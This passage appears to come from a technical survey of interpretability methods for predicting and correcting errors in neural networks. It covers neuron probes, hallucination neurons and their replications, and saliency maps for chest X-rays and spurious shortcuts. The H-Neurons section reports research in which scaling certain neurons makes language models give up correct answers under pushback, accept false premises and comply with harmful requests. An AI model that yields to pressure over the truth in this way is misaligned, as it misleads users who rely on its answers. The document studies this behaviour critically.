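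They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers. Subtracting the probe's direction from the activations raised accuracy by at most four percentage points, and asking the model to revise answers flagged by the probe did not help. Choosing the solution with the lowest error score out of 12 gave 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for a majority vote. Blending in activations from a correct solution at equal strength reduced the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 65% to zero.

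Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal is "diagnostic, not causal". Their evidence that it is diagnostic is strong, but the experiments don't establish that it isn't causal, because blending activations from two different texts can break a model whether or not the error signal matters. In the 7-billion-parameter model, subtracting the error direction on problems with mixed results raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, though that may mean only two more correct answers out of 15. The safer conclusion is that the signal predicted errors well but did not provide a reliable way to fix them.

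### Warning signs in individual neurons

Probes usually combine thousands of activations, but *NeuReasoner* monitors a small set of neurons for characteristic changes over time. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) looked in a middle layer for neurons that contributed strongly to the model's output throughout a failure. They report that some of these neurons spike sharply during calculation errors, while others rise and fall regularly when the model gets stuck in a loop. A third set distinguishes easy questions from hard ones, so that the model can stop thinking early on the easy ones.

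To measure these patterns, NeuReasoner splits a neuron's activity over time into waves of different frequencies. If $\tilde P(f)$ is the share of the variation at frequency $f$, the sign of a loop is a large value of

$$r_{\text{dom}} = \max_f \tilde P(f)$$

An activation that alternates between 1 and 5 has all its variation at one frequency, so the value is 1. Irregular activity spreads over many frequencies and gives a lower value. A small network uses such measurements to detect the failure. On test data, the detectors caught 85% of calculation errors and 94% of loops, with overall accuracies of 87% and 86%.

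Another language model, GPT-5, supplied the labels for these tests, so the detectors learned to match its judgements. The accuracies are also hard to interpret without knowing what share of segments contained a failure, for the same reason that accuracy is a poor score for descriptions of rarely active neurons.

When a detector fires, NeuReasoner inserts a marker that the model has learned to follow with a diagnosis and a correction. On MATH500, a set of mathematics problems, this raised the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model from 93.3% to 96.3%. Without the detector for calculation errors, the model reached 94.5%. The detectors are clearly useful, but Dong and colleagues did not compare them with markers inserted at random moments or with detectors that watch random neurons, so some of the gain could come simply from making the model check its work more often.

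### Mapping a language model's strengths and weaknesses

Predictors of this kind judge one run or answer at a time. A closer relative of Barlow's failure rules is Competency Gaps, which summarises a language model's performance over whole benchmarks. Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, calculate a score for each sparse autoencoder feature $c$ on each benchmark:

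$$\chi_c = \frac{\sum_i m_i\, s_{c,i}}{\sum_i s_{c,i}}$$

Here $m_i$ is the model's mark on question $i$, from 0 to 1, and $s_{c,i}$ is the feature's average activation on that question. The score is the model's accuracy with each question weighted by the feature's activation. For example, if a feature has an activation of 0.9 on a question the model gets wrong and 0.1 on one it gets right, its score is 0.1/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.1. The feature's final score is the average of its scores across the benchmarks.

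On Llama 3.1 8B and ten benchmarks, the method gave high scores to features for programming and for offering help. Features for politely refusing requests, cooking times and checking palindromes were among the lowest-scoring. The method also checks for gaps in the benchmarks, and 314 features were almost never active on any of the ten. One of these was described as "The assistant explaining why it needs more information".

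Bohacek and colleagues point out that a feature may score low only because it is active on hard questions. A feature that appears mainly in a difficult mathematics benchmark will score badly even if the model does no worse on those questions than on the rest of the benchmark. Comparing each feature's score with the model's average on the same benchmark would remove part of the problem, and matching questions by difficulty would remove more.

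The feature names can also mislead. One feature that scored badly was named for adjusting the contrast of images, although Llama 3.1 8B handles only text. The researchers traced its activity to text about image editing. A language model used as a judge rated between 5% and 35% of the features as relevant to each benchmark, which means that many scores are for features with little connection to what the questions test.

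The scores barely changed when the researchers repeatedly left out a random fifth of the questions. This suggests the scores are stable, but it doesn't show that a low score predicts mistakes on new questions about the same subject. The researchers also found similar themes when they analysed Llama's marks using features from another model, Gemma 2 2B. Using another model's features is convenient when a model has no sparse autoencoder of its own, but, as with Barlow's borrowed features, the summary then describes the questions Llama gets wrong rather than what happens inside Llama.

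BehaviorBox (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) also uses a sparse autoencoder to find where language models do well or badly, but without using the activations of the models it compares. For each word in a text, the autoencoder receives the probabilities that the two compared models gave to that word, along with 768 numbers from a separate model, Longformer, that represent the word in its context. The resulting features describe kinds of text that one model predicts better than the other, such as archaic spellings or quotation marks in dialogue.

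BehaviorBox therefore summarises the models' behaviour. It uses only their output probabilities, so it can't reveal anything about their hidden neurons. However, Tjuatja and Neubig did test it on new text. They used its features to predict whether Llama 2 13B or OLMo 2 13B would write certain strings more often, then let both models write freely. Six of the eight predictions held at the 5% significance level, including that Llama would write more tabs and OLMo more commas. Three remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight predictions at once.

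## Hallucination neurons in language models: intervention and replication

*H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reported that fewer than one in a thousand of a language model's neurons are enough to predict hallucinations (plausible but false statements), and that changing these neurons changes the model's behaviour. Two groups retested the claim in 2026, with results that partly disagree.

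### Finding the neurons

Gao and colleagues sampled ten answers from the model to each question in TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions. They kept 1,000 questions for which all ten answers were correct and 1,000 for which all ten were wrong and none was an admission of ignorance. GPT-4o marked the tokens that made up the answer itself, so that filler such as "The answer is" would not dilute the signal.

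The neurons they studied are in the feed-forward blocks, the part of each layer that processes every token separately. A very active neuron can still matter little if its outgoing weights are small, so they measured how much neuron $j$ contributes to its block's output at token $t$:

$$c_{j,t} = \frac{\|h_t^{(j)}\|}{\|h_t\|}$$

Here $h_t$ is the block's output vector, $h_t^{(j)}$ is the part from neuron $j$, and the bars stand for length. If the neuron's part has length 0.3 and the whole output has length 10, the contribution is 0.03. For each response, they averaged the contributions separately over the answer tokens and over the other tokens.

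They then fitted a logistic regression to recognise the answer tokens of false responses. The answer tokens of true responses and all the remaining tokens served as counterexamples, so that the classifier would not simply pick neurons that are active in every answer. Fitting means minimising

$$-\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i) + \lambda \sum_j |\theta_j|$$

where $x_i$ is a list of contributions, $y_i$ is 1 if they come from a false answer and 0 otherwise, and $\theta_j$ is the weight of neuron $j$. The second term, the L1 penalty, keeps the number of neurons small. Each unit of weight costs $\lambda$, even when the weight is close to zero. If giving a neuron a little weight improves the fit by less than $\lambda$ per unit, the best weight for it is exactly zero. The L2 penalty uses $\theta_j^2$ instead of $|\theta_j|$. A weight of 0.01 then costs only $0.0001\lambda$, so nearly every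 neuron that helps at all keeps a small weight.

Gao and colleagues call the neurons with positive weights H-Neurons. Their number depends on $\lambda$, which Gao and colleagues chose to maximise the classifier's accuracy plus the model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the neurons suppressed. This left about 35 of the 348,160 neurons in Gemma-3-4B. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) used a fixed penalty and kept 9 neurons for the same model and dataset.

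To test the classifiers, Gao and colleagues took one response per question and balanced true and false answers, so guessing would score 50%. They compared the H-Neurons with equal numbers of randomly chosen neurons, whose accuracy is in brackets:

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ (biomedical questions) | Questions about invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4% (61.7%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
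| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

Classifiers using H-Neurons clearly outperformed those using random neurons in almost every model and setting. Gao and colleagues write that this held in all of them, but the Llama-3.1-8B classifier, which used only about nine neurons, did worse than guessing on invented entities.

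The random neurons also did better than guessing, which suggests that many neurons carry some of the signal. Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026) tested this in *NeuroActiSep* with a different ranking method. On TriviaQA, their selected neurons beat random ones from the same layers at every set size from 4 to 256, with the largest advantage in the smallest sets. With several thousand neurons, random sets did slightly better on the dataset they had used for the ranking. The average AUROC for Mistral was 0.829 with random neurons and 0.825 with selected ones.

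They read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything, and still predicted false answers on TriviaQA with an AUROC of up to 0.84. Much of the signal is therefore present before the model answers. In Gao and colleagues' training data, the true and false answers belong to different questions, so a neuron that responds to obscure subjects could separate them just as well as one that helps to invent an answer. Comparing true and false answers to the same question, as Yuan and colleagues did, would distinguish these two kinds of neuron. That comparison needs questions that the model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, but the training data includes only questions with ten right or ten wrong answers.

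### Scaling the neurons up and down

To test whether the neurons affect behaviour, Gao and colleagues multiplied the neurons' activations by a factor $\alpha$ between 0 and 3 while the model generated text. A factor of 0 switches the neurons off, 1 leaves them unchanged, and 3 triples their activations.

They measured how often the model accepted a false premise, such as a question about a cat's feathers, and how often it adopted false statements from a passage in the prompt. They also replied to the model's answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and counted how often it gave up a correct answer. All three rates generally rose with $\alpha$, as did compliance with harmful requests on a fourth benchmark. The average slope was 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If these are percentage points per unit of $\alpha$, tripling the neurons' activations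 instead of switching them off raises the rates by about seven to nine points. Some rates fell over part of the range, and in Gemma-3-4B the rate of giving up correct answers rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues explain these results as over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy the user even when that means being untruthful or unsafe. On this view, a model hallucinates because the user expects an answer. If so, neurons found with trivia questions should also affect how a model handles pushback or a misleading passage, and they did. This supports the explanation because the benchmarks for these behaviors played no part in selecting the neurons.

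There are other possible explanations. Tripling dozens of activations could damage the model's knowledge or reasoning, which would also make it accept more false premises and defend its answers less well. Switching the neurons off disturbs the model too, but it tended to have the opposite effect, which counts against this explanation. But Gao and colleagues don't report scaling random neurons by the same factors, which would test it directly. The passage test is also ambiguous, because a model that answers from the text it was given may be doing what the user wants.

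The signal exists before a model is trained to be helpful, which further complicates the explanation. Gao and colleagues applied their classifiers, without retraining, to the base versions of the models, which had not yet learned to follow instructions. The classifiers still worked, with an AUROC above 0.86 for the Mistral models on TriviaQA. They argue that learning to predict text already rewards a fluent guess over an admission of ignorance. That is plausible, but a signal for obscure subjects would also appear at this stage.

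None of these benchmarks measures whether suppressing the neurons reduces ordinary factual errors. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. Where suppressing H-Neurons had the strongest effect, it cut the hallucination rate from 17.75% to 0.25%, but the model's average score on three tests of general ability fell by 17.42 points. Some of the improvement may be a side effect of this damage, because a model that rarely commits to an answer also makes few false statements. Wu and colleagues' own method gives every neuron its own scaling factor, chosen to disturb ordinary text as little as possible. It cut the hallucination rate to 0.75% and lowered the average ability score by only 0.06 points, so changing neurons doesn't have to reduce general ability as much as suppressing H-Neurons did.

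### Do the same neurons work for other subjects?

In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (April 2026), Vaddi and Vaddi trained classifiers in six domains and tested each on all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 across domains. It fell in all five models, by 0.160 to 0.294. They conclude that hallucination has no universal neural signature and that each domain needs its own detector.

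In September, Cavus and colleagues found much better transfer. Using Gemma 3 4B, they trained classifiers on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into a search engine. AUROC averaged 0.73 across the six transfers between these datasets, compared with 0.83 within a dataset. The classifier trained on TriviaQA did better on BioASQ (0.868) than on TriviaQA itself (0.811).

Differences in the tests explain much of the conflict:

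| Study | Data | Neuron contribution | Results on other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | trained on TriviaQA, tested on other factual questions | share of the block's output | 63% to 76% accuracy on NQ-Open and BioASQ |
| Vaddi and Vaddi | one set of open factual questions, two multiple-choice sets, three classification tasks | not divided by the block's output | average AUROC 0.563 |
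| Cavus and colleagues | three sets of open factual questions | share of the block's output | AUROC 0.626 to 0.868 |

Vaddi and Vaddi ask open questions only in the general-knowledge domain. In the other domains, the model picks a legal holding or a science answer from a list, labels the sentiment of financial news, judges whether an action is wrong, or decides whether code has a security flaw. They count every wrong answer as a hallucination, although a model that mislabels the sentiment of a sentence has not invented a fact.

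When the answer options are fixed, a classifier can also predict errors by detecting which answer the model gives. Suppose a model says "yes" too often in one task, so that most of its errors are "yes" answers. A neuron that is active for "yes" will then predict errors. If most of the errors in another task are "no" answers, the same neuron will predict correct answers there, and the AUROC will fall below 0.5. Vaddi and Vaddi found several such values, including 0.256 for a classifier transferred from law to moral judgement in Phi-3.5-mini. They suggest that some neurons have opposite roles in different domains, but a bias towards certain answers could produce the same numbers.

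Transfer was best between law and science, averaging 0.698 and 0.722 in the two directions. Vaddi and Vaddi attribute this to the logical reasoning that both require. But these are also the only two multiple-choice sets, so the shared format could be the reason.

The studies suggest that a detector trained on factual questions often works on other factual questions but shouldn't be trusted on a different kind of task. It may need a new alarm threshold even for another set of factual questions. The BioASQ classifier had an AUROC of 0.626 on TriviaQA, but at its original threshold its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on true and false answers) was 50.2%, no better than guessing.

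### Why the choice of neurons is partly arbitrary

The L1 penalty finds a small set of neurons that predicts well, but other sets may predict just as well. Suppose neurons A and B always make the same contribution, and the best fit requires their weights to add up to 2. The classifier's predictions are identical for every row of this table:

| Weight of A | Weight of B | L1 penalty | L2 penalty |
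|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

If neurons A and B are identical, the L2 penalty is smallest when the weight is split evenly between them, while the L1 penalty is the same however it is split. Real neurons are never exactly alike. If B's contributions happen to be 1% larger than A's in the training sample, a weight of 1.98 on B has the same effect as a weight of 2 on A, so L1 keeps B and drops A. In another sample, A's contributions may be slightly larger, and then L1 keeps A. A tiny accident of sampling therefore determines which neuron L1 keeps, even though the result looks like a discovery about that neuron.

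Cavus and colleagues propose five checks for this kind of claim. The first three concern the selection itself, and these are the results for Gemma 3 4B:

| Check | Warning sign | TriviaQA | BioASQ | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected neurons with a correlation above 0.7 (positive or negative) to an unselected neuron | more than about 30% | 7 of 10 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 4 |
| Overlap between selections from resampled data | below 0.7 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.45 |
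| Selected neurons that also rank at the top with an L2 penalty | below 50% | 10% | 25% | 0% |

Of the 22 selected neurons, 19 had a close substitute. The overlap is the intersection over union (IoU) of two selections, so two sets of ten neurons with an overlap of 0.47 share about six. That is too few to treat the list as definitive, but random draws from 348,160 neurons would almost never share even one, so the fits do repeatedly select some of the same neurons. Vaddi and Vaddi found a similar overlap, 0.467 on average, when they refitted their classifiers with different random seeds.

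The result of 19 out of 22 would be more informative with a baseline of randomly chosen neurons. With so many candidates, most of those neurons might also have a partner with a correlation above 0.7. The result shows that substitutes exist, but not that H-Neurons have more of them than other neurons do.

The fourth check scales the neurons and compares the effect with that of random neurons from the same layers. The fifth repeats the selection on other datasets and models. The TriviaQA and BioASQ selections shared four neurons, TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared one, and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. Yet the NQ-Open classifier had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, so selections with no neurons in common can capture much of the same signal.

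In a study of invented references, *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) tried to make neuron selection more stable. They added a small L2 term to the L1 penalty, which encourages the classifier to keep correlated neurons together. They then refitted the classifier on 20 random halves of the data and kept only neurons that appeared in more than 60% of the fits. Without the L2 term, two correlated neurons might each appear in half of the fits, and the rule would discard both.

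### What suppression did in the replication

Cavus and colleagues report that suppression had a statistically significant effect that random neurons did not reproduce. These are the accuracies they measured, on 500 questions with five random seeds:

| Model and dataset | Unmodified | Neurons switched off | Neurons doubled | "Random baseline" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, TriviaQA | 49.6% | 47.2% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
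| MedGemma 4B, BioASQ | 48.6% | 47.7% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

Switching off the selected neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on TriviaQA (about 12 of 500 questions) and 0.9 points on BioASQ (four or five of 500). The significance tests compare these results with the unmodified model, not with the random neurons. The table's last column has no margin of error and no stated scaling factor. If it gives the accuracy with random neurons switched off, doing so lowered accuracy by 1.4 points on TriviaQA, more than half the effect of the selected neurons, and raised it by 1.8 points on BioASQ, a larger change than the selected neurons caused. The table therefore doesn't establish that the selected neurons have a greater effect than random ones.

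Suppressing these neurons also made the model less accurate, which is unexpected if they promote false answers. On TriviaQA, correct answers fell from 248 to 236 out of 500. But Cavus and colleagues count a refusal as a wrong answer, so the drop doesn't show whether the model hallucinated more. The other 264 could all be false statements, in which case suppression made hallucination worse. Or they could be 164 false statements and 100 admissions of ignorance, which would be a great improvement over 252 false statements. Over-compliance predicts something like the second case, since a more cautious model also gives up some lucky guesses. Counting refusals separately would show how many of the wrong answers were false statements.

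How the neurons were selected could also be responsible. Gao and colleagues scaled only neurons with positive weights, whereas Cavus and colleagues treat every neuron with a non-zero weight as an H-Neuron, so some of theirs may have negative weights and contribute more to true answers. Doubling the neurons' activations also lowered accuracy in both cases, which fits a general disturbance better than specific control over hallucination.

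Vaddi and Vaddi found no significant effect. When they switched off the selected neurons in three models, the rate of wrong answers changed by 0.19 percentage points (p = 0.316). Tripling the neurons' activations had no larger effect. Most of their tasks offer a few fixed answers, and a small change in activations may rarely be enough to change a model's answer.

Chen and colleagues improved accuracy on some parts of a reference but not others. Suppressing the title neurons in Qwen2.5-32B raised the share of correct titles from 76.3% to 82.8%, and suppressing the author neurons raised the share of correct author lists from 17.5% to 23.7%. With about 100 references per condition, each gain is about six references. Accuracy fell for years and venues. Suppressing random neurons lowered accuracy on all five parts, including a 16-point drop on titles. That drop is surprisingly large for at most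 224 neurons out of 1.77 million, and it makes the selected neurons look better by comparison.

A single random set is a weak baseline because nobody knows how typical it is. In *Creativity and Hallucinations Share Mechanisms in LLMs*, Glazer, Orgad and colleagues (2026) compared their interventions with 200 random ones. They studied parts of the network larger than neurons, and found several linked to creative writing whose removal raised accuracy on factual questions more than the random removals did. Testing many random sets of nine neurons in the same way would show whether 2.4 points is an unusual result.

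### Detecting, influencing and locating

H-Neurons can be used to detect false answers to factual questions, since several groups have predicted such answers from small sets of neurons on new data. There is good evidence that the neurons influence whether a model accepts false premises and gives in to pushback, though it lacks a random baseline. The evidence that they influence factual accuracy is weak. The claim that hallucination is located in these neurons goes further, because it means that the model depends on them in particular when it makes something up.

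*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes an experiment in which a small language model chose between two cities as the capital of a country. Switching off 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right city by 27%, while switching off 12 random neurons had almost no effect. Researchers usually take such a result as evidence that the selected neurons store the relevant knowledge. However, the preference barely changed when Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries, because the activations are nearly the same whatever the country. The model's answer depends on these activations, but there is no evidence that they contain information about the question. Setting H-Neurons to zero could likewise remove something the model always needs, so replacing their activations with values from correctly answered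 questions would be a better test.

In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions that require two steps, such as a riddle that requires identifying Simba, the hero of *The Lion King*, to reach the answer, the villain Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question about the hero made the models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two non-overlapping subsets were each enough to change the preferred answer. One of these subsets could pass every test of influence, but a researcher who had found only that subset would be wrong to say that the answer depended on it alone.

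Cavus and colleagues propose a similar test for H-Neurons but have not yet run it. They would scale the correlated neurons that the L1 penalty left out and compare the effect with that of scaling the neurons it kept.

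## Do the explanations help find errors? Tests of heatmaps and of neuron summaries

A neuron description may not help anyone notice a mistake, even if it is accurate and changing the neuron changes the output. Whether it helps depends on the people or software using it as well as on the network. Researchers have tested this more directly for heatmaps than for neuron summaries, and the results for heatmaps are mostly poor.

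### Heatmaps as a warning on chest X-rays

Developers of medical classifiers often show a heatmap beside each prediction so that a reader can notice when the model has relied on the wrong part of the image. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether heatmaps provide information about errors beyond what the model's own confidence provides. They trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They then ran both on 25,554 other X-rays from three sites: the NIH, Stanford Hospital and a pair of hospitals in Hanoi. Each model checked each X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart, making 303,768 decisions in total. When a model reported a finding, it was wrong between 47% and 66% of the time, depending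 on the model and site.

To let software judge a heatmap, Chapagai and colleagues reduced it to one number, the anatomical enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution inside the chest region}}{\text{share of the image that the region covers}}$$

Attribution is the importance that the heatmap assigns to the pixels. If the chest region covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, $E$ is 1.5. A map that spreads attribution evenly over the image has an $E$ of 1.

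They compared enrichment with confidence, which is how far the model's score was above its threshold for reporting the finding. These are the results for Grad-CAM on the convolutional network. Each AUROC is the chance that a correct report scores higher than a wrong one. The last column gives the change from adding enrichment to a detector that already uses confidence and the agreement between the model's predictions for the X-ray and its mirror image.

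| Site | AUROC, confidence | AUROC, enrichment | Change from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH (training hospital) | 0.646 | 0.484 | +0.002 |
| Stanford | 0.607 | 0.487 | −0.009 |
| Hanoi | 0.685 | 0.618 | −0.023 |

For the transformer, the largest gain on reported findings was 0.005. The confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 for either model at any site. LIME and SHAP, which Chapagai and colleagues could run on at most 500 X-rays per site, gave similar results.

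In Hanoi, enrichment helped somewhat to identify the convolutional network's errors. Keeping only the half of its reports with the highest enrichment lowered the share of wrong reports from 56.6% to 50.3%, while keeping the half with the highest confidence lowered it to 42.1%. But at the NIH, among reports with equal confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong. The detector had learned this relation at the NIH, so in Hanoi it treated high enrichment as a sign of error when it should have treated it as a sign that the report was correct.

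Much of this reversal probably comes from the mix of findings. Suppose that maps for an enlarged heart always have high enrichment, maps for a lung lesion always have low enrichment, and enrichment is unrelated to errors within either group. If 70% of a hospital's heart reports and 50% of its lesion reports are wrong, reports with high enrichment are more likely to be wrong. The relationship reverses at a hospital with the same lesion error rate but only 30% of heart reports wrong. A monitor that applies one rule to every finding will therefore behave differently from hospital to hospital, even if the heatmaps do not change.

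There is also a simpler reason for the weak results. For a network built like DenseNet-121, the Grad-CAM map before the removal of negative values, $M^c$, adds up to the class score:

$$\frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j M^c_{ij} = y^c - b_c$$

Here $Z$ is the number of positions in the map, $y^c$ is the score for finding $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The map shows the evidence at each position, and the score adds up that same evidence, so the map is not an independent check on the score. The location of the evidence could still be informative, but a false report of a lesion usually comes from something in the chest that resembles one. The convolutional network's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong reports.

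No radiologists took part in the study, so it does not show that heatmaps are useless to them. Enrichment is also a coarse measure, since a map over the wrong lung can score as well as one over the right spot. A radiologist would notice the difference. But in a separate comparison, the peak of the convolutional network's map fell inside the area that radiologists had outlined for only 57.5% of findings, compared with 88.8% for the points that other radiologists marked as most representative.

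Enrichment was more informative about whole hospitals. When the convolutional network reported a finding, its maps became significantly less concentrated on the chest for five of six findings at Stanford and four of ten in Hanoi. Some of the transformer's maps became more concentrated and others less. A hospital could track such averages without labels to learn that its X-rays differ from the training data, but it would not learn whether the model had become less reliable. The convolutional network ranked patients better in Hanoi than at the NIH, with an average AUROC of 0.893 against 0.829 on the same ten findings, although cleaner labels in Hanoi may explain part of that.

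In *Global Saliency*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2019) had already proposed combining heatmaps across a whole dataset. Using images of skin lesions, they add up the attribution that falls on one kind of object, such as ink marks on the skin. The total estimates how much a classifier relies on ink in general, which a single heatmap can't show.

The most serious failure in the X-ray study can be found without an explanation method. The share of cases of oedema (fluid in the lungs) that the convolutional network detected fell from 42.4% to 0.8% at Stanford. The network still ranked patients with and without oedema well, so the threshold chosen at the NIH was wrong for Stanford. A table of miss rates for each finding reveals this if somebody has labelled a local sample.

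### Shortcuts that nobody has mentioned

Ribeiro and colleagues' example of the snow behind the wolves suggests that heatmaps are good at exposing shortcuts, although anyone who designs such an experiment already knows the shortcut is there. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied users who do not know about the shortcut in advance.

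They planted the shortcuts themselves, in classifiers for hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds. The shortcuts were a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. The tag, for example, was pasted onto every training X-ray of a child before puberty. They counted a model as spurious if adding the planted signal to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to the affected class. For a normal model, the figure had to be below 10%.

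They compared the heatmaps of the two kinds of model using a similarity score that is 1 for identical images and almost 0 for two random ones. On hand X-rays with a tag, heatmaps from a spurious model scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The methods can therefore confirm a suspicion about a visible tag. However, heatmaps from a normal model, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61 against the same map, so a careful engineer could easily reject a sound model. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

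Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to judge a dog-breed classifier. Participants saw its predictions with one of three kinds of explanation, or with none. SmoothGrad produces heatmaps by averaging the gradient over many noisy copies of the image. Influence functions pick out the training images that most affected a prediction. TCAV uses hidden activations: a simple classifier learns the direction in a layer that separates images with a concept, such as stripes, from images without it, and TCAV measures how sensitive the class score is to movement in that direction. The researchers warned only some of the participants about possible spurious signals. Everyone rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). These are the median ratings:

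| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Spurious model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Spurious model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Only participants who had both a warning and TCAV rejected the spurious model. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that, without a warning, none of the methods was effective. This slightly understates the effect of SmoothGrad and TCAV, whose users rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one even without a warning. But their median rating of 3 means they were undecided, and an undecided engineer may well release the model. Influence functions lowered the rating of both models, so they seem to have made people more cautious without helping them tell the models apart.

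TCAV is the closest of the three to a neuron-based summary, since it uses hidden activations to describe what a whole class depends on. Its result is encouraging, but like every method that starts from a list of concepts, it can miss a signal that isn't on the list. When the list left out the planted signal, the scores for the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between spurious and normal models. Methods that use the network's own neurons to choose what to examine, such as Barlow or Summit, might avoid this problem, but Adebayo and colleagues did not test them.

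### Information that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations do contain the missing information. They replaced the human judge with a trained classifier. For each planted signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks to recognise simple computer-generated shapes. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind, then tested whether it could identify which kind had produced the explanations from the remaining 60. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy, and guessing would score 0.5.

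In theory, the judge's average loss measures how much the two sets of explanations overlap. For an ideal judge,

$$\text{loss} = 1 - D_{JS}$$

where $D_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 bits for identical distributions and 1 bit for distributions that never overlap. Real judges fell too far short of the ideal for this estimate to be reliable, so Cardozo and colleagues used accuracy instead.

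They tested heatmaps, influential training images and a method that reads a short list of concepts from the hidden activations:

| Shapes | Planted signal | Heatmaps | Training images | Concepts from activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat (dSprites) | square | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Flat (dSprites) | stripe | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| Flat (dSprites) | noise | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Solid (3dshapes) | square | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
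| Solid (3dshapes) | stripe | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Solid (3dshapes) | noise | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

On the solid shapes, the judge could almost always tell from a heatmap whether a network was spurious, even when the picture did not contain the signal and belonged to an unaffected class. Cardozo and colleagues could see nothing in those heatmaps that revealed the difference. Adebayo and colleagues' results fit this finding. On hand X-rays without a tag, the heatmaps of spurious and normal models differed, with a similarity of only 0.35 to 0.39 for three of the four heatmap methods. But an engineer without a normal model to compare against would not know what a normal heatmap looks like.

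The judge had an advantage no engineer has, because it was trained on labelled explanations of 140 networks, half of which used the shortcut it had to detect. The signal was unknown only in the sense that nobody described it to the judge. The experiment shows that the explanations contain information about the shortcut, but not that anyone could use such information to find an unfamiliar shortcut in a single network.

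The concepts from activations did worse than heatmaps in five of the six tests. This is evidence against the idea that hidden activations always make better explanations, but the tests compared only particular methods. A heatmap has one number per pixel, while this method reduces the activations to a few concept labels. That discards most of the information in them, though any readable summary has to discard some. The judge's success with heatmaps is also not evidence that people could understand them.

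### What people made of neuron summaries

Singla and colleagues tested Barlow with two groups of people. The first group, 312 crowd workers, gave 5,971 answers about 1,200 visualisations, each of one neuron. The neurons were the ten most informative about errors in each of 120 groups of images. For each neuron, the workers saw the images that activated it most, heatmaps of those images, and copies altered to activate it more strongly. They described the neuron and rated how easy this was and how confident they felt.

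For more than 800 of the 1,200 neurons, both average ratings were above 3 out of 5. Heatmaps were named the most useful view in 43% of the answers, and heatmaps together with the altered images in another 32%. Singla and colleagues had found that the top images alone can be ambiguous, for instance when they all show sky, water and ground. Heatmaps, used here to explain a neuron instead of a prediction, therefore account for much of the summary's readability.

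These ratings do not show that the descriptions were right. All five workers can find a neuron easy to describe and still miss half of what activates it, as Oikarinen and Weng's results on top images suggest. Singla and colleagues also analysed how well the workers' descriptions agreed, but workers can agree on a description that is wrong or incomplete.

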